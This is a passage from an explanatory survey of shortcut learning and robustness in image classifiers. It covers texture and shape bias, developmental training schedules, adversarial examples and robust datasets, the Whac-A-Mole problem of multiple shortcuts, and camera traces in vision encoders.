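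The researchers conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, which fits this explanation. However, edge maps look so unlike photographs that what a network learns from them may not carry over well. The edge-map experiment shows that shape bias is not enough for robustness, but shape bias could still contribute to it.

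A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already learn many of the features they need to recognize blurred images and to classify by shape. The researchers froze the filters of a network trained only on photographs and adjusted just the numbers that rescale and shift each filter's output. Adjusting them on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on such pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted pictures raised its number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. The method is impractical as a remedy because the developer would have to know the type of damage in advance. But the result resembles the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues that networks underused what they had learned about the birds in Waterbirds.

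### Cropping, colour and blur

A developer can also weaken texture bias without repainting images. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced part of the bias to the usual practice of training on a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its texture. When they cropped around the centre instead, ResNet50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

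One experiment tested whether convolutional networks simply find shape harder to learn. It used large letters made up of many copies of a small letter, such as an H made of tiny S's. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Simplicity bias therefore doesn't fully explain texture bias, and the training images and the way developers crop them must account for much of it.

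Next, they added ordinary image alterations one after another, and tested the networks on drawings of the ImageNet classes as well as photographs:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
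| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Most of the improvement on sketches came from colour distortion and blur, which did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The later steps doubled the shape bias but added only 1.5 points on sketches and lowered accuracy on photographs by almost six points. One would expect shape bias to matter most on sketches, since they contain hardly any texture. The table is a good reason not to use shape bias as a target when choosing training data.

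### Training in the order of infant vision

Newborn babies have blurred, washed-out vision that sharpens over months and years. Some researchers think this helps people learn to recognise things by their overall shape. One piece of evidence is that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble perceiving how the parts of a face are arranged, even after surgery. Several recent projects therefore train networks on degraded images first and sharp ones later.

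The largest effect on shape bias comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, by Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025). They used measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to set a schedule for blur, colour and contrast. In the version they studied most closely, each pass through the training images represented two months of life. On 1.5 million photographs, a standard ResNet50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A more severe schedule raised shape bias to 83%, but accuracy fell by about four points. The most severe schedule reached a shape bias of 90%.

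Contrast mattered much more than blur. When the researchers tested the parts of the schedule separately, contrast gave a shape bias of 73% and blur gave 41%. To simulate poor contrast vision, they split each image into waves of different widths and deleted the weakest. The strong, broad waves that remain carry mostly the outlines of objects.

Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose contents are arranged to form a hidden shape. A standard ResNet50 identified the shape in 8.7% of them, and a network trained on repainted images did so in 14.3%, despite scoring high on the cue-conflict test. The network trained with the most severe schedule reached 36.2%. The mildest schedule had not reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it reached only 16.4%, so large gains in recognizing hidden shapes seem to require some loss of that accuracy.

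It is less clear whether the order of the images matters or only their variety. Lu and colleagues found a lower shape bias when they shuffled the schedule in time. But training on the shuffled schedule still includes degraded images at the end, while training on the original schedule ends with sharp images like those in the test.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks without labels on video from a camera worn by a young child. For the first 30% of training, the pictures either went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, or showed the same range of colour and blur in shuffled order. The rest of the training was standard for both groups. On damaged pictures, the shuffled networks' error scores were 5 to 20 points higher in all four combinations of architecture and training method, which is fairly good evidence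 that order has an effect. However, shape bias rose by only 0 to 9 points over standard training, and it was measured on just three kinds of object.

A simpler experiment found almost no benefit from order. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained networks on the small CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 epochs and blurred all the images in the first 40, less and less strongly. Later epochs still included some blurred images, so that the network would not forget how to handle them. They compared this with blurring a random fifth of the images throughout:

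| Training | Error on ordinary images | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred first, then mostly sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| A fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Sharp first, then mostly blurred | 15.0% | 36.0% |

The reversed order did very badly, but it also included far more blurred images than the others, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of order. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison. Between those two, the schedule gained 0.4 points on damaged images and lost about as much on ordinary ones. For a developer with labelled photographs, mixing in some blurred copies is simpler and seems to work nearly as well.

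### When texture or colour is the evidence

All these methods assume that shape is the core feature, which is reasonable for cats and trucks. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test on five medical image datasets and five datasets of aerial and satellite images, training a new ResNet50 on each.

Most of the medical networks lost a substantial part of their accuracy when the pictures were grey; the exception was a network for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Disrupting shape harmed the medical networks less than it had harmed networks for everyday photographs. The networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended most on texture, and also noticeably on colour. That makes sense, because a ploughed field or a residential district has no characteristic outline, and people also recognise it by its repeated pattern.

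A cue that developers want to weaken in one field, such as texture, may be the core feature in another. Where texture is the core feature, repainting images in random styles could remove that evidence and leave the network with little to learn from. It might also make the network rely more on some other unwanted cue.

The suppression test measures which features a network uses, so it cannot settle whether the network should use them. In the tissue slides of Camelyon17, staining varied between hospitals and served as a shortcut. But the stain also makes the cells' structure visible, so a network that ignored colour altogether would lose some of the evidence for a tumour. A safer alteration would vary the colours only as much as they vary between laboratories. This requires slides from several laboratories, or a pathologist who can say which colour differences are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

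## Datasets rebuilt to keep only robust features

Besides visible features such as texture and colour, image classifiers use patterns too faint for people to notice. Altering these patterns can change a network's answer without visibly changing the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tried to remove the patterns by rebuilding every training image.

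### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. To make "small" precise, researchers fix a set Δ of allowed changes, usually in one of two ways:

- No single colour value may change by more than ε. If ε is 8/255, each red, green or blue value, on its scale from 0 to 255, can move by up to 8.
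- The overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, may not exceed ε. Here colour values run from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a limit of 0.5 spread evenly would move each value by about 2 steps out of 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, search for perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD):

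1. Start from the image, or from a random point close to it.
2. Work out which slight change to each pixel would raise the network's loss.
3. Change the pixels a little in that direction.
4. If the total change is now over the limit, move back to the nearest allowed image.
5. Repeat from step 2.

This is like training in reverse, because the parameters stay fixed while the pixels change to make the loss larger. Adversarial training combines the two. For each batch, PGD first finds harmful versions of the images, and the network then trains on those:

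θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under attack. An early CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46%. Adversarial training takes much longer than standard training because every update requires a new round of attacks, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

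It also changes the learning algorithm. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether changing only the images would let standard training produce a robust network.

### Useful and robustly useful features

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

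E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average in the second formula is below zero, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

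An example adapted from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, shows how this can happen. Suppose each image consists of 10,001 numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The others average 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one of these 10,000 numbers matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the noise mostly cancels out in their average, whose sign is right 99.9% of the time.

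Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise. Shifting all 10,000 against the label moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is now wrong 99.9% of the time. In terms of the two formulas:

| Feature | Average of y · f(x) | After the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the other 10,000 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

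Standard training favours the second feature because it is more accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for data like these, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however many images it trains on. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

### Building the robust dataset

Nobody can list the features of real photographs like this. Ilyas and colleagues therefore let an adversarially trained network decide which features to keep, on the theory that such a network relies mostly on robust ones. For CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

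1. Train a ResNet50 adversarially, with a limit of 0.5 on the overall size of the perturbation.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the second image's pixels, in 1,000 small steps, until the network's internal features for it are as close as possible to those for x. In symbols, find the image x_r that minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where g gives the numbers that enter the network's last layer.
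4. Give the result the label of x and add it to the new dataset.
5. Train a new network on this dataset in the standard way.

Starting from a random image is meant to make the features the robust network does not use useless for predicting the label. If a rebuilt frog image starts from a picture of a truck, any faint truck patterns the network does not use should remain. Across the whole dataset, these leftover patterns are unrelated to the labels. This assumes that adjusting the features the network uses does not also change the others.

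As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. In this non-robust dataset, the pictures still look mostly like their starting images, so a picture labelled "frog" may show a truck. The table gives accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs:

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
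| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset made a network somewhat robust, though far less so than adversarial training did. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not create robustness by itself. The pattern also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images do not simply encode the first network's parameters.

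Part of the shortfall comes from differences between the rebuilt images and real photographs. In a version built from random noise instead of random photographs, robust accuracy at size 0.25 was 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on new images rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

### Images that look mislabelled

A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to train a classifier. The researchers used PGD to alter each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, they picked the wrong class at random. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". Nearly every label in either version would look wrong to a person.

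Networks trained on these images still classified many ordinary photographs correctly. Their accuracy was 63.3% with random classes and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 10% by chance. The networks must have learned "deer" from the faint patterns added to the cats, and the same patterns must occur in real photographs of deer.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a flaw in the random version. Pushing a picture towards "deer" can also very slightly strengthen its robust deer features. The random labels have no connection with the visible animals, so nothing counteracts this small hint. A linear classifier trained on only the robust features of the random version reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

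In the shifted version, the visible animal consistently matches the wrong label, and the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%. Against the shifted labels, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network that reached 43.7% scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the animals.

That preference depends on the details of the attack, though. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the shifted experiment with a limit on each colour value. The network scored 23.7% on the ordinary labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. It still did better than chance on the ordinary labels, but relied more on the visible animals.

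### Why balancing and more data would not help

Unlike spurious cues, non-robust features keep predicting the label on ordinary new images, and fail only when someone deliberately alters them. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar photographs that other researchers collected later. The network trained on shifted labels was 44% accurate on this set, and the network trained on random labels was 55% accurate.

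This rules out the simpler remedies. Balancing depends on images in which the cue and the label disagree, and in the numerical example random noise produces only about one such image in a thousand. Collecting more images of the same kind would only make it easier to learn which faint patterns go with which label.

The definitions also count many of the shortcuts in earlier sections as robust. A lake behind a bird still looks like a lake after every pixel has changed by two steps out of 255, so on Waterbirds the background is a robustly useful feature. An adversarially trained network could rely on it, and the rebuilt dataset would then preserve it. The same is true of a clearly visible watermark. Rebuilding might remove a very faint cue, such as a scanner's noise, but Ilyas and colleagues tried it only on everyday photographs.

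### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not use features of the data at all. The method attacks one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, on the correct answer. Each step changes the pixels to reduce

loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the true class

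This search avoids patterns that really belong to deer photographs, because the ten other networks would probably respond to them too. The altered images still fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The network trained on them was 2.5% accurate on the ordinary labels and 75.9% accurate on the shifted labels. It learned to call cats "deer" because it learned nothing about real deer from the perturbations.

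Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to find. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule could still classify the images correctly if every pixel changed by up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. After a ResNet18 had fitted nearly all of 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its classification of almost every test image. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels; stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network.

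In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from such bugs and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing every bug would still leave the non-robust features, because standard training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this argument.

The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts anything. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but point out that such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-label experiment. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless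 part, so a network trained on the result would do badly on ordinary photographs.

### Do the features matter to other ways of learning?

All these experiments trained networks on labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture.
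- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features, using labels, and tested it on ordinary images. The table shows results for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each figure is the accuracy as a share of what the same method reached when trained on the original images:

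| Training images | With labels | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust dataset | 88.0% | 77.5% | 86.1% |
| Non-robust dataset | 64.5% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The contrast was less extreme on CIFAR-10, where contrastive learning scored 43.3% on the non-robust dataset. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

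But the comparison disadvantages the non-robust dataset more than it appears to, because most of its pictures show objects unrelated to their labels. If a picture of a truck is labeled "frog", a network trained without labels will probably learn features of the truck, which do little to help the linear classifier predict "frog". In the robust dataset, the visible object matches the label. The low scores may therefore reflect how conspicuous the features are as well as how useful they are.

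The two groups also mean different things by "useful". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label on new images. Li and colleagues do not dispute that non-robust features are useful in this sense to networks trained with labels. That is enough to make such a network vulnerable, regardless of what other training methods would learn.

### Robustness from data alone

If a better training set could make standard training robust, developers could share it and avoid the cost of adversarial training. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tried to create such a set without starting from a robust network. Their method, adv-KIP, optimises the training images directly. It uses kernel regression, which approximates a very wide neural network and has a formula for the trained model's predictions:

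f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures how similar two images are. The formula can be used to calculate, without retraining, how changing any training pixel would affect the finished model. The method repeatedly draws other images from the original dataset, perturbs them with PGD to raise the model's loss, and adjusts X and Y to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

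The researchers then trained ordinary networks on the rebuilt dataset. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies for a small convolutional network when attacks can change each colour value by at most 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, some of which do not use the gradients that PGD uses to calculate how to change each pixel.

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
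| Standard, adv-KIP images | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack shows that neither altered dataset produces the robustness measured with PGD, which had put both well ahead of adversarial training. Networks trained on either dataset became so confident about the images they classified correctly that the loss around those images was almost flat. This left PGD with almost no gradient to follow, so it missed harmful perturbations close to the images.

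This result casts doubt on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, who had checked their network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with another gradient-based attack. Tsilivis and colleagues, however, allowed much larger changes and trained without the usual random flips and crops. Moving every colour value by 8/255 gives a change with an overall size of about 1.7, more than three times the larger limit in the original experiment.

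Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the original limit of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 8.2% without flips and crops and 19.5% with them, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. The robust dataset therefore seems to give some protection against very small changes, but almost none against the larger ones researchers commonly test. Tsilivis and colleagues also report failures on the published version of the dataset, similar to their main result, so the outcome probably depends a good deal on the training settings.

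### Why the rebuilt images fall short

The robust dataset might fail because its networks still have bugs of the kind Nakkiran found, or because non-robust features have survived in the images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, devised a score to tell these apart. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one and compare the four networks' average output for an image before and after the attack:

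score = (change in the four networks' output) / (typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes)

A score near 1 means other networks also assign the altered image to a different class, so the attack probably changed features of the data, while a score near 0 means the attack exploited a bug in one network.

In a standard CIFAR-10 network, both kinds were common. With a limit of 1/255 on each colour value, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Very small attacks thus mostly used bugs, and larger ones mostly used features. Bugs were also fragile. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the attacked network's correct label for about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples.

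A network trained on a robust dataset had a robust accuracy under PGD of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so bugs explain little of the gap there. The network trained on the robust dataset had apparently learned non-robust features again.

To check further, the researchers used this network to rebuild the dataset again. The new pictures looked mostly like their starting images, as they do when an ordinary network guides the process. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. Adversarial training forces a network to combine them in a way that withstands attack. A dataset contains only the finished pictures, so standard training can pick out the non-robust features again.

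The score relies on the assumption that networks trained from different random starting points learn much the same features, which may not hold for every architecture or dataset. Crawford and colleagues also expect many attacks to use a mixture of bugs and features. Even so, the second rebuilt dataset supports their explanation independently of the score.

### The need for a robust model

Ilyas and colleagues' method starts from an adversarially trained network, so it requires all the computation of adversarial training, plus 1,000 optimisation steps for every training image. The network trained on the rebuilt dataset is less accurate and much less robust than that first network, so a developer who wants a robust classifier would do better to use the first one. The rebuilt dataset can still be convenient for training other architectures with ordinary software, but it has mainly been useful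 for studying where adversarial examples come from. The adv-KIP method needs no robust network, but its protection disappeared under AutoAttack.

Rebuilding a dataset this way also requires choosing which image changes a feature should remain predictive under. Small pixel changes are a reasonable choice for photographs of frogs and trucks because they leave the object recognisable. But in a medical scan, a faint pattern could be a real sign of disease, and a dataset rebuilt to exclude fragile features might lose it.

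## Several shortcuts in the same dataset

Waterbirds has one planted cue, the background, and researchers usually judge a method by how much it reduces a network's reliance on that cue. But ordinary photographs contain many cues, and a network that stops relying on one may rely on another instead. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this problem after the arcade game and built two tests to measure it.

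### UrbanCars

Each image in UrbanCars is a composite of a car in the centre, a background, and a second object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban, such as an alley, or country, such as a forest road. The second object is either urban, such as a stop sign, or country, such as a cow. These combinations give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, compared with four in Waterbirds.

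In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of the pictures. So does the object, independently of the background. For each type of car, this gives four groups:

| Background | Object | Share of that type's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Does not match | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Does not match | 4.75% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% |

When the background and the object point to the same label, that label is correct 99.7% of the time, so a network gains little from learning about the car.

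Worst-group accuracy mostly measures the last row, where both cues mislead, and can't show which of them a network relies on. Li and colleagues therefore start from the in-distribution accuracy, which is the average over the groups weighted by their shares of the training set. They then measure how far accuracy departs from it when one cue misleads:

background gap = accuracy where only the background mismatches − in-distribution accuracy

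The object gap is the same measure for pictures where only the object is mismatched, and the combined gap is for pictures where both cues are. With standard training, a ResNet50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of −15.3 points, an object gap of −11.2 and a combined gap of −69.2. It was still right for 82% of the pictures when only the background was mismatched and 86% when only the object was, but for just 28% when both were. The combined gap is far larger than the other two added together, probably because one matching cue can usually make up for a mismatched one.

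### Fixing one shortcut and worsening another

The table gives results for several methods from earlier sections and for the researchers' own method, the last layer ensemble, described below. The second column lists the cues whose labels each method used in training.

| Method | Labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
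| CutMix | None | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | None | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
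| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last layer ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the backgrounds by subsampling eliminated the background gap but more than tripled the object gap. Balancing the objects did the reverse. With labels for both cues, subsampling nearly closed all three gaps, but it left only 1% of the training images, and accuracy fell to 71.1%.

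The results for Just Train Twice depend on when the first network stops training. After one epoch, that network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore mainly reveal the cue it is using when training stops, and no single stopping point reveals both cues.

Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues count Chang and colleagues' method as amplifying the background shortcut, but the gap grew by only 0.7 points.

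### Does a wider gap mean more reliance?

A wider gap can appear even if the network relies on the remaining cue no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows why with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training images in which it matches the label. The core feature has a strength too, based on how often it indicates the right label. If the cues are independent given the label, logistic regression adds the strengths of those that point to the right label and subtracts the rest:

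margin = s_core + Σ s (matching cues) − Σ s (mismatching cues)

The answer is correct if the margin is positive. If the training images pair a cue with the labels at random, that cue adds nothing to the sum.

In UrbanCars both cues have ρ = 0.95 and a strength of 2.94. Suppose the car's shape alone indicates the right type 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.20. For a picture in which the shape is clear, the margins are:

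| Training images | Only the object mismatches | Both cues mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.20 (right) | −3.68 (wrong) |
| Backgrounds randomised | −0.74 (wrong) | −0.74 (wrong) |
| Both cues randomised | 2.20 (right) | 2.20 (right) |

Randomising the backgrounds makes the classifier fail on pictures with a misleading object. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer cancels out its influence. Alavi proves that in this model, performance on the worst group never drops as more cues are randomised, but performance on other groups can.

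The subsampling results fit this account fairly well. With balanced backgrounds, the object gap and the combined gap were almost equal, as expected if the network ignored the background. Compared with a standard network chosen using the same labels, accuracy rose from 29% to 57% where both cues misled and fell from 87% to 56% where only the object misled. Pictures of the second kind are 19 times as common in the training set, so a developer who expects a similar mix of pictures later would lose more accuracy than they gained. CutMix, by contrast, lowered accuracy from 28% to 10% where both cues misled, so that network probably did rely more on the background.

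Alavi then tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the label in 90% of the training images. Randomising only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses from randomising one cue are much smaller than those on UrbanCars, perhaps because Alavi edited the images and kept them all, whereas balancing the UrbanCars backgrounds discards 90% of the images.

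Randomising only one of the cues also made bad edits more harmful. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other type in 5% of the edited images but kept the original label. When Alavi randomised only the backgrounds, these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network tolerated more of them when both cues were randomised.

### The watermark on the cartons

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has a watermark like this, and a standard ResNet50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

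The ImageNet-W test adds a transparent watermark to every validation picture. The presence of such a watermark seems to matter more than its wording, so this one repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". ResNet50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, from less than 0.1%. Its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7.

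The rise in carton accuracy is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the fall in overall accuracy, which could be partly due to the watermark across the middle obscuring the object. Versions of CLIP lost only 4 to 5 points overall but still gained 12 to 16 on cartons. Some of them were trained on LAION, a web collection in which pictures of cartons have similar watermarks.

### A separate last layer for each shortcut

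Li and colleagues propose a remedy for shortcuts that a developer can list in advance:

1. For each shortcut, choose an alteration that changes the cue. For ImageNet, they added watermarks, repainted pictures in other styles and swapped backgrounds. For UrbanCars, they swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car.
2. Train one last layer on the unaltered images and another on each kind of altered image. All of them use the same earlier layers.
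3. Train one more layer to recognise which alteration, if any, an image has had.
4. For a new image, combine the scores of the last layers, giving more weight to those whose alteration the image seems to have.

This last-layer ensemble changes the network as well as the data. It uses separate layers because one alteration can work against another. For example, repainting a carton preserves the watermark and may make it stand out more.

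On ImageNet, they retrained only the last layers of a ResNet50. The first two columns of figures show how adding the watermark changed accuracy, and the others show the loss on repainted pictures and on objects with random backgrounds:

| Alteration in training | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Repainted | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
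| Watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Repainting | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background swaps | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, last layer ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each alteration reduced reliance on the cue it targeted. The evidence that it strengthened other shortcuts is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons comes from three images, and the other increases are half a point or less.

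The ensemble did well on all four measures, but the image alterations used to train it closely resemble the tests. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions not made by style transfer, and on it the ensemble reduced the loss only from 56.2 to 54.9 points. An ordinary photograph with an unusual background might show no sign of alteration, and the method would then rely mostly on the layer trained on unaltered images.

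### Traces of the camera

Nobody could have listed the shortcuts in the next experiments by looking at the pictures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. They looked for traces of how the image was processed, such as the amount of JPEG compression, and how it was taken, such as the camera's make or exposure setting.

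They first trained a linear classifier to predict these properties from the features. Using features from some vision-language models, it identified which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had more than 80% of the time. To test for the make of camera, the researchers blacked out the central 95% of each photograph, so that its subject could hardly help, and used different photographers for training and testing. Guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time. The classifier exceeded 20% with every vision-language model and 30% with some, but did not exceed 30% with any self-supervised model.

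They then tested whether the traces interfere with recognition. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and used each encoder's features to find the matching picture. One encoder was nearly perfect when the non-matching pictures came from a different type of camera than the query, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Vision-language models were the most affected. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 were generally the least sensitive to image processing, and some supervised networks were in between.

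Ramos and colleagues suspected that vision-language models keep these traces because their developers alter the training images less. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that models also keep the traces because they help predict the label or caption. In the web collection Re-LAION-2B, for example, photographers used longer lenses for football than for plots of land. The researchers also measured the link between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet, which on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.047 in the usual version and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but this is weak evidence because the training recipes differed slightly and a dataset with more classes can score higher by chance.

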